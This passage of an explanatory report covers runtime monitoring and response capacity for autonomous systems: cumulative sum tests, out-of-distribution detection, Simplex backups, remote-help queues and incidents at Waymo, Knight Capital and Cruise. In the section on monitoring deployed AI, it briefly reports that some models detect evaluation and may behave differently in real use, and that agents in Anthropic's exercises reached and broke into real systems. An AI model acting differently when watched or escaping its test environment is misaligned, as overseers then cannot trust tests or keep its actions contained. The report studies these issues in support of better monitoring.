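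The service robot had no such margin. If its monitor had checked speeds only every second step, the alarm could have come one step late, and a delay of one step was enough to cause the collision. A monitor therefore has to update often enough to meet the deadline.

The survey also recommends watching for gradual decline. A robot may replan more often, take longer to finish tasks or need more help from people. Its safety margin may be shrinking even though no single event counts as a failure, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many small changes.

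### The cumulative sum test

Suppose a driverless taxi does a test stop from 20 m/s at its depot every night. With healthy brakes, the stopping distance averages 41 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Brake wear then raises the average to 42 m. One test is not enough to establish this increase, because even a car with healthy brakes takes more than 42 m to stop about one night in six.

The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence. Let x be the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the normal average. The monitor starts with S = 0 and after each reading calculates

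S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes S tend to fall while the brakes are healthy. The "max" keeps S from going below zero, since otherwise a long run of good nights could lower S enough to hide a later fault.

In the following example k is 0.5 and h is 5, and the wear begins on night 5.

| Night | Stopping distance (m) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
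| 1 | 41.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 40.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 41.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 41.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 41.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 42.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 42.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 41.4 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 42.7 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 41.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the ninth night of wear. No single reading is more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal, so a monitor that only checks whether each reading is at least 3 standard deviations from normal would have missed the change.

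*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the best k as half the shift that engineers want to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. S then tends to fall by 0.5 a night when the brakes are healthy and rise by 0.5 a night when they are worn, so with worn brakes it should reach 5 in about ten nights. A smaller k is better for detecting small shifts but detects large ones more slowly.

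Engineers often run a second sum, with −x in place of x, to detect shifts in the other direction. Unusually short stops could mean, for example, that a speed sensor reads too high and the car was going slower than 20 m/s. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes a table of how many readings this two-sided test needs on average before an alarm. The table compares the test with a monitor that reacts only to single readings more than 3 standard deviations from normal.

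| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading test | Cumulative sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum test finds a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading test, with slightly fewer false alarms. The single-reading test is faster for a sudden shift of three standard deviations, so it makes sense to run both.

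An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives nearly the same figures and also shows the effect of changing h. For a one-sided test, the average number of readings before an alarm is

L ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166. With no shift and h = 5, L is about 938. SAS, another software maker, gives the rule for combining the two sides, 1/L = 1/L₊ + 1/L₋, which reduces 938 to 469. For a shift of one standard deviation, the result is 10.3.

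| Limit h | Readings needed to find a shift of 1 | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3 | 169 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 469 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 1,286 |
| 8 | 16.3 | 9,556 |
| 10 | 20.3 | about 70,700 |

Each increase of 1 in h adds only two readings to the delay but makes false alarms nearly three times as rare.

### False alarms in a large fleet

One false alarm every 465 nights is about one every 15 months, which is no trouble for the owner of a single taxi. A company with 4,000 taxis would have between eight and nine false alarms every night. Testing 20 measurements per car would raise that to about 170 a night, and testing them every minute instead of every night would raise it to about 248,000 a day.

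Suppose the company tests only stopping distance, once a night, and four cars a month develop worn brakes. Its staff would receive about 258 false alarms a month and four real ones. Mechanics who find nothing wrong 98% of the time may stop looking carefully.

Raising h to 10.5 would reduce the false alarms to about one a month, but detecting the wear would take about 21 nights instead of 10. The company could instead keep h at 5 and have each suspect car make ten more test stops the next morning. The average of ten stops has a standard deviation of 0.32 m. If the company calls in a car only when this average exceeds 41.5 m, it eliminates about 94% of the false alarms and keeps about 94% of the real ones. That leaves about 15 false alarms a month and adds one day's delay.

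These figures assume that the normal average and spread are known and that each reading is independent of the others. Even then, they are only averages. In simulations by SigmaXL, a statistical software vendor, the number of readings before an alarm varied widely.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a wet week would lengthen every car's stopping distance and could set off hundreds of alarms at once. The pattern of alarms would at least help engineers find the cause. A single alarm suggests a fault in that car's brakes, alarms across one city suggest the weather or the test surface, and alarms in every car with the latest software suggest the update.

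### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A camera can capture objects that nobody listed in advance, and a program trained to sort objects into ten classes may put an unfamiliar one into the nearest class with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector that estimates how much a new input differs from the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection.

A simple version measures distance from the average. Suppose the pedestrians in the training data have an average height of 1.7 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and an average speed of 1.4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The detector calculates

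D = √[((height − 1.7) / 0.1)² + ((speed − 1.4) / 0.3)²]

and flags anything with D above 4. A person 1.75 m tall on an electric scooter, travelling at 4.4 m/s, has a D of about 10. The program may still classify the rider as a pedestrian, but the flag warns that its predictions about pedestrians may not apply. Practical detectors often use hundreds of numbers from inside a neural network instead of height and speed. Others use the program's own confidence, or check whether several separately trained programs disagree.

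If the rider stops at a kerb, D falls to about 4.7, still above the limit because pedestrians in the data are usually walking. The detector can find differences only in the features it measures, so a rider who rolls at walking pace has a D of only 0.5 and gets no flag, although the scooter could accelerate at any moment.

Most flags may also be false. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of familiar objects. Out of 100,000 objects, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. A car that braked for every flag would disrupt the traffic behind it and possibly endanger it.

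Unfamiliar objects may be harmless, and serious failures can involve familiar ones. Waymo's cars had stopped for school buses before driving past them, so the problem was probably not that the buses looked unfamiliar. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that detection is useful only if the rest of the system represents the uncertainty and acts on it.

### Safety performance indicators

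A company also needs to connect what its monitors find to its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes this connection with safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false.

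Lagging indicators count results such as accidents or interventions by human drivers. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. For the claim that a driverless car waits for school buses, a lagging indicator might be the number of buses passed illegally. With a threshold of zero, Waymo's first school-bus violation would have been enough to prompt a review of the claim. A leading indicator might be how often a waiting car calculates that it is blocking the bus.

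A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that a system is safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that the absence of harm in the records may reflect light use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. The survey recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated attempts and corrections by people, as well as harm.

### Lowering confidence quickly

An indicator that only marks a claim as true or false cannot record growing confidence or growing doubt. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions, to do this. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

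b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a program that detects traffic cones. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief was 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

The monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method adds the new results to the old ones, then moves part of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations.

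This example assumes that two of the ten frames are violations and ignores the extra uncertainty. Adding the new counts would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The disbelief for the ten frames is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the penalty moves the same share of the belief, belief falls to about 0.80. Someone watching the figure would notice this fall much more easily than one of 0.0007.

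The drawback is that the figure no longer estimates how often the program works. Under this simplified version of the penalty, belief in a program with a violation in one frame out of twenty would fall steadily, even if the program was no worse than on the day of its release. Herd and Heinemann chose a quick response over agreement with ordinary probability, so it is best to treat the result as a warning level.

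In driving simulator tests of the method, belief in the claim dropped when some cones hid others from view, and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive provided too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty.

In these tests, the simulator gave the monitor the true position of every cone. A real car has no such reference to show which cones it missed. Detections made moments later at closer range, lidar data, or a person checking the recordings might reveal the missed cones, but each of these can be wrong too. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same cone stays hidden for several seconds.

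### Finding the conditions where a system is weak

The cone monitor gives one confidence figure for a claim, which can hide a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn, and combines these estimates according to how often each combination occurs.

They applied this to a program that detects objects in BDD100K, Berkeley's public collection of road images. The results for detecting people were as follows.

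| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days and conceals how badly the program did in fog. (These are results for single images. A car takes many images of the same person as it approaches, so it would not necessarily miss a third of all pedestrians.)

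The fog result is already strong evidence of a weakness, although Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to restrict the system or collect more data, because it rests on only 22 people. If the program really found 65.3% of people in fog, the chance that it would find 5 or fewer out of 22 would be about 1 in 18,000. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, which may not be true if several people appear in the same image.

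Combining the method's separate estimates for people gives 0.653, the same as simple pooling, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from conditions with few observations and from not knowing exactly how often each condition occurs. Simple pooling understates the uncertainty because it treats thousands of observations on clear days as if they also showed what happens in fog.

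In operation, the car may be unable to identify its conditions with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain, the method adds 0.8 of each success or failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. Errors in identifying the conditions can badly distort small records. Suppose the system wrongly files 22 observations of people on clear days under fog, and the program detected the person in 14 of them. The estimate for fog then rises from 0.25 to 0.43, although the misfiled observations are only about 0.5% of the clear-day data. Herd and colleagues found the same effect when they deliberately misfiled evidence.

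The first test used 5,000 simulated events in eight kinds of conditions, and the estimates approached the true failure rates. This suggests the software works, but it is little evidence that the method would work on real roads, because the simulated events were made to fit the method's own assumptions. Each new condition that may be present or absent also doubles the number of records, so most of them would soon be empty. If nobody has included a condition, such as a lorry blocking the view of a police officer, the method mixes its good and bad cases, as the pooled figure did.

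### How monitors fail

Every monitor depends on a model of its own. The service robot's assumption monitor needs a correct measurement of each obstacle's speed, and the taxi's cumulative sum test needs the right normal average. Chance and colleagues also describe the design of the "oracle" as an unsolved problem. The oracle is the part of a monitor that decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. That decision is easy for a limit of 8 hours but harder for a rule such as "do not cut in", because someone first has to decide how small a gap counts as cutting in.

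A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a car sends its distance from the vehicle ahead to a remote monitor, and the connection fails while the distance is 50 m. If the monitor keeps using the last value, it will report a safe distance for as long as the connection is down. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap would close in 2.5 seconds. Timestamping every reading and raising an alarm when the latest one is too old solves this particular problem.

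*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways monitors fail, including stale data, incomplete coverage, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts. It recommends that engineers specify what happens when a monitor fails, and that protection on the machine itself keep working when a remote service fails. Some attacks produce the same readings as a healthy system, so no monitor of those readings can detect them.

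Adding a monitor can be risky, or at least seem risky to operators. American commanders left data recorders off their Patriot missile systems because of this worry. Recorders that can only receive data from a system would help to address it.

### Monitoring deployed AI

Methods for monitoring AI systems that work on computers are less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It reports wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI after release, but few established methods and no common vocabulary.

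They divide the work into six questions:

- Does the system still work as intended?
- Does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Is it transparent to people and of good quality?
- Is it secure against attack and misuse?
- Does it follow the relevant rules?
- Does it benefit people on a large scale?

None of these questions is directly about whether the design's assumptions still hold, although a failed assumption could affect the answer to any of them. The report catalogues difficulties and expert opinions but does not test any monitoring method. The difficulties include detecting gradual change, keeping records across many computers, and persuading companies to share information about incidents. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. If so, monitoring after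 release could reveal behaviour that no test before release would.

Few papers on validating AI agents focus on whether the results stay valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating AI agents and found that only 14 were mainly about this question, while 105 were mainly about how agents behave.

Some useful monitors for AI agents need no new research. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises relied on the assumption that the test machines had no internet connection. A small program on each machine could have tried to reach an outside address every minute, and a single success would have been enough reason to disconnect the machine. Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, would have had to agree on who was responsible for disconnecting it. The agents that broke into real systems worked for between 10 and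 34 hours, so even an hourly check would have found the connection long before they finished.

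## The capacity to respond

An hourly check would have found the internet connection in Anthropic's exercises, but someone would still have had to disconnect the machines. Monitoring is useful only with response capacity, meaning the people, authority, tools and time to act on a problem before it causes harm.

### The time condition

A response prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until harm

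A car travelling at 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 41 m to stop. If an obstacle appears 60 m ahead, the car has 19 m to spare, which gives it just under a second to detect the obstacle and decide to brake. A computer can easily do this, but a remote helper probably can't. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and the company's American helpers, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The image has to reach the helper and the reply has to return, so the helper would have between 0.45 and 0.65 seconds to understand the scene and respond. Waymo's helpers therefore answer requests from cars that have time to wait, rather than watching for obstacles.

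Slower responses can deal with problems that faster ones cannot.

| Response | Usual time | What it can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board fallback | Milliseconds to seconds | Brake, stop or switch to a simpler controller | A safe action that is still possible |
| Remote help | Seconds to minutes | Answer a question the machine cannot resolve | A connection and a free helper |
| Pausing the fleet | Minutes to hours | Keep other machines away from the same problem | Someone with the authority to do it, and somewhere for the machines to go |
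| Software update | Days to months | Remove the cause | A correct diagnosis |
| Recall | Weeks to months | Put the defect and its repair on record with a regulator | A way to reach every machine |

The fast responses give people time to carry out the slow ones. A car that stops safely can wait minutes for a helper, and a paused fleet can wait weeks for an update. In November 2026, Waymo halted freeway rides in all five areas that had them while its engineers worked on the closed-lane problem (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The software fix for the Patriot battery at Dhahran came a day late, but regular restarts would have protected the battery until it arrived.

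Hamad and Steinhorst argue that each machine needs its own way to respond to attacks, because the central offices that handle attacks may take days or weeks to respond and depend on a connection the attacker may have cut. They would keep the central offices too, since a single machine cannot detect a pattern across a fleet. They also point out that many cheap devices cannot receive updates remotely.

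### A simple backup for a complicated controller

The best controller for a machine is often too complicated for anyone to verify, particularly if it learned from data. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could use such a controller without having to trust it. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" explains the idea, which works as follows:

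1. Engineers write a simple backup controller and prove, using a model of the machine, that it can keep the machine safe from a certain set of starting states. This set is the recovery region.
2. The complicated main controller normally runs the machine.
3. At regular intervals, a switch calculates the worst state that the main controller could bring about before the next check.
4. If the backup could still recover from that state, the main controller stays in charge. If not, the backup takes over at once.
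5. The switch can return control once the machine is well inside the recovery region.

For example, take a drone flying towards a wall at 2 m/s, which has to stay 0.2 m away from it. The backup brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs v²/(2a) = 0.5 m to stop, and it may seem that the switch can wait until the drone is 0.7 m from the wall. But if the switch checks only every 0.1 seconds, a faulty main controller could accelerate at 4 m/s² until the next check. The drone would cover 0.22 m and reach 2.4 m/s, and it would then need 0.72 m to stop with only 0.48 m left. The switch has to act at

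0.22 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 1.14 m

If it checks every 0.01 seconds instead, 0.74 m is enough. Faster checks let the main controller do more of the flying.

The great strength of Simplex is that this calculation holds however badly the main controller performs. But the backup and the switch still depend on a model. If a weak battery reduces the braking to 3 m/s², a drone that switches at 1.14 m may have 0.92 m left when braking starts but need 0.96 m to stop. It then uses up the 0.2 m margin and hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. Simplex would also have failed to save the Crazyflie if the switch had used the same wrong position estimate as the controller.

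Simplex also assumes that a safe action exists. A drone can hover, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that no response is safe for every machine, since a robot that stops suddenly while balancing or carrying a load may fall or drop it. An attacker may also trigger a safety response on purpose, as in the simulated chemical plant.

### Human help as a queue

A driverless car that cannot decide what to do usually stops and requests help. Whether help comes in time depends on how many other cars are requesting it.

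Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once in 50 hours, and a request takes 3 minutes. The company receives 20 requests an hour, which take

20 × 3 = 60 minutes

of work, so one helper is fully busy. One helper is not enough, though, because requests come at random and the helper can never make up for time lost in a quiet spell. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published a formula for this kind of queue in 1917, for telephone exchanges. It gives these average waits if requests are independent and their lengths vary randomly around 3 minutes:

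| Helpers | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 60 seconds |
| 3 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1 second |

Four helpers look generous, since each is idle three quarters of the time. Now suppose something affects the whole city and each car requests help every 10 minutes. The company receives 6,000 requests an hour, which is enough work for 300 helpers. (The true number is nearer 230, because a car doesn't send new requests while someone is helping it.)

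With four helpers, most of the fleet would soon come to a halt. About 620 cars would be stopped after 10 minutes and 940 after half an hour. In the long run, only about 13 cars would be moving at any time, and the average wait would be 12 hours.

Large fleets are more exposed than small ones to a problem that affects every car at once. When requests for help are independent, their random ups and downs partly cancel out, so a large fleet needs fewer helpers per car. A company that staffs at that lower level has fewer spare helpers per car when such a problem occurs.

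Outsiders cannot easily check how much reserve a company has. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on letters from seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their cars need help. A prompt answer can also be wrong. The report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information.

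### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote helper to confirm they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that waiting cars added to the congestion.

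Waymo (2026) gave more detail in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cars detect the first dark lights, without much trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |

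Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to move the car in the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic. (The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to count stops as cars.)

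The timing fits the queue explanation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. It is less clear why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge after the sun set at about 5 p.m., but Waymo has not confirmed this.

It is also unclear how short of helpers the company was. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, noted that the company left out the number of requests and the response times. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If a request takes 3 minutes, 70 helpers can answer 1,400 an hour. Even if all of them had served only the 829 cars, the queue would have grown if each car requested help more than once every 36 minutes. A car that reaches a dark light every two minutes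 would reach that rate by requesting confirmation at one light in 18.

A mobile network failure is another possible explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A bystander couldn't tell a car that cannot reach a helper from one waiting in a queue for help. Waymo's accounts don't mention a network failure. Both problems may have contributed, but more helpers would solve only the queue.

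The city's emergency services also had to wait for Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo car. Staff called Waymo's emergency line at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to that line, including one that lasted 53 minutes. The calls totalled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold.

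This was partly foreseeable, because dispatchers had called the same line five times during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and the largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A suspension stops new rides, but the cars still have to get through the same dark junctions to park. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, observed that some stalled cars were also blocking others. Helpers may therefore have had to free them in a particular order. SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

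Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right about the queue, since a car that waited for confirmation was doing what its designers intended, although they had designed the rule for one uncertain car at a time.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The second change is better because one decision then covers the same request from hundreds of cars. It won't help if an earthquake blocks the roads but the lights stay on.

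The California Public Utilities Commission has not settled whether Waymo now has enough capacity to respond. Its staff asked the company about its procedures for major disruptions, then approved an expansion of the service in August 2026. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) finds the answers responsive and the passenger safety plan complete, but does not set a number of helpers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

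### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had more warning than Waymo but less time once the harm began. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router received 212 small orders from customers. Over the next 45 minutes it sent millions of orders to the stock market, which resulted in more than 4 million trades, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

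The cause was a partial update, like the Patriot's. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician did not copy new code to one of the router's servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order. But programmers had moved the feature that did this and never retested the code.

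An internal system detected an error about an hour and a half before the market opened. Before trading began, it sent staff 97 emails that identified the error and referred to the router, but nobody acted on them. Advisor.ca notes that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so it would be unfair to say that staff ignored an alarm. The firm had given nobody the job of deciding what the messages meant.

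Once trading started, the staff had to diagnose the fault while it was costing them money. In one attempt to fix it, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

Knight could have stopped the router without diagnosing the fault. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second. A broker may split an order into several trades, but even if Knight had set a limit of ten trades per customer order, or 2,120 in total, the router would have reached it in about a second and a half at that average rate. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* similarly concludes that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Halting is a fairly safe fallback for a trading program, although it leaves customers waiting for their shares.

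### The Cruise car that pulled over

For a car, the choice of fallback is harder. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), seriously injuring her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car's response, pulling over to let traffic pass, would have been correct after a minor side collision.

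The car's model of the scene was wrong in two other ways, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car had little reason to move because it was already in the lane beside the kerb, but it did not register this. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her.

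A remote helper could hardly have prevented this. The car reached 7.7 mph, a speed at which it would cover 20 feet in less than two seconds, so the on-board software that had misread the collision also had to make the decision. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote team saw.

The designers could still have chosen a fallback that depended less on reading the collision correctly. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging them, and h the harm of blocking a lane. Staying still is better when

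pH > (1 − p)h

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay where it is whenever p is above about 0.1%. After an impact close to a pedestrian, it would need very good evidence to bring p below that. This reasoning doesn't justify stopping every time a car is unsure, because h was much larger in San Francisco, where one of the blocked vehicles was an ambulance.

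### Graceful extensibility

Engineers can prepare a fallback for a side collision or a blackout once they have thought of it. David Woods of Ohio State University studies how people and machines cope with emergencies, including those that engineers have not anticipated. His 2018 paper "The theory of graceful extensibility" defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to stretch its capacity when a surprise takes it beyond its limits. A system without this ability is brittle, meaning that it works well up to its limits and then fails suddenly.

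Woods sets out the theory in ten general statements, and the main argument runs like this:

1. Every helper, team or company has a finite capacity to adapt.
2. Events beyond that capacity will keep happening.
3. Each of them therefore needs a way to gain capacity as it approaches saturation, the point at which it has nothing left to respond with.
4. None can do this entirely alone, so it depends on its neighbours, who may add to its capacity or use it up.
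5. People's estimates of their own capacity are usually wrong, so they have to keep checking them.

Woods adds that a system near saturation behaves differently from the same system under a normal load. The queue shows why. With four helpers and 20 requests an hour as the normal load, Erlang's formula gives:

| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 second |
| Twice normal | 16 seconds |
| Three times normal | 1½ minutes |
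| Three and a half times normal | 4½ minutes |
| Four times normal | Grows without limit |

If the team were cut to two, the queue would grow without limit at only twice the normal load. A manager who looks only at the first two rows would conclude that the company can cope with almost anything, and might make this cut because a one-minute wait seems tolerable.

The theory describes the San Francisco power cut well. Waymo had estimated its capacity from smaller outages. When its helpers were saturated, it drew on its neighbours, as firefighters moved cars and dispatchers waited on hold. These neighbours were also short of capacity. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day.

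### What spare capacity costs

The obvious objection is that this would be expensive. The company with 1,000 cars would need about 226 more helpers on duty around the clock to be ready for a day when each car requests help every 10 minutes. At $30 an hour each, they would cost about $59 million a year, or $163 per car per day. They would have almost nothing to do, and a rival without them would be cheaper and, on nearly every day, just as safe.

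This is a good objection to keeping idle staff, but there are cheaper kinds of spare capacity. Waymo has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists on call. On-call staff cost less but take time to arrive, so they help only if something else keeps the situation under control until then. The company can also reduce the demand. At 3 p.m. on the day of the power cut, Waymo was already bringing some cars back because its own buildings had no power. If it had also stopped taking new passengers across the blacked-out area then, it would have lost an afternoon's fares but had two hours to clear the streets before the surge. But someone must be willing to give up those fares before anything has gone wrong, and most such pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

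The objection about measurement is harder to answer. A company can count its helpers but not the surprises they could handle. The reasoning can also become circular, if every system that survives a surprise is judged extensible and every one that fails is judged brittle. Woods's statements are too general to use for predicting which of two companies will cope better, or for deciding how much reserve either should buy. They are more useful as a list of questions to put to a company than as a theory to test.

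A company can measure some of the answers, including how far its load can rise before waits become dangerous, how long it takes to bring in more people, and how long it takes to get its cars off a street. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies take part in joint exercises, on paper and on the road. Any exercise has to use a scenario that somebody thought of, but the times it measures are useful beyond that scenario. Responding to an earthquake would require the same telephone line, helpers and clear street as responding to a power cut. If dispatchers spend 53 minutes on hold in a power-cut drill, they would probably wait at least as long in an earthquake.

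## Safety cases and rules for systems in service

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its stated use. If a company's safety case claims that emergency workers can reach the company quickly, and a drill leaves dispatchers on hold for 53 minutes, the company should withdraw the claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires project teams to produce an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and to maintain it while the equipment is in use. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also requires a safety case. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mind the Gaps* that the safety case for a driverless car should show that it drives safely in all conditions that meet the assumptions about its surroundings.

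### A robot crossing the road

Suppose a company wants its delivery robots to cross a street at a pedestrian signal. One small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot is off the road before the traffic starts to move |
| Evidence | The slowest of 500 test crossings took 10 seconds, and the signal gives at least 15 |
| Assumption | The ramp up to the far pavement is clear |

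In the first month of service, a robot reaches the far side and finds a van parked across the ramp. It stands in the road for 40 seconds while the lights change and cars steer round it.

All the evidence is still true, but the robots' 10-second crossing time and the 15-second signal support the claim only if the ramp is clear. Another 500 test crossings with a clear ramp would not show that the claim holds when the ramp is blocked.

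How much one van blocking the ramp weakens the safety case depends on how the company worded its assumption. If the company assumed that the ramp is always clear, the van disproves the assumption. If it assumed that the ramp is blocked at most once in 10,000 crossings, and the robots had made 8,000 crossings by then, the company should keep counting, because a rate of once in 10,000 would give a 55% chance of at least one blockage. The second wording is better because people can compare it with data, but someone must then decide whether a robot may stand in traffic once in 10,000 crossings.

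The company might decide that the robot should look at the ramp through its camera before setting off. This adds two assumptions, that the camera can see the ramp from across the street and that nobody will park there in the next 10 seconds. The robot also spends longer on the near pavement, which may undermine a claim elsewhere in the safety case that it never blocks a wheelchair there. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this the ripple effect, where one change can make many others necessary. Engineers struggle to find them all in badly organised documents.

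A standard quoted in the same paper calls for checking any change in a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case. If a safety case for the Patriot had listed the assumption that it would run for only a few hours at a time, this check would have exposed the problem in Saudi Arabia even if nobody knew about the clock error.

### Approval once, or revision in service

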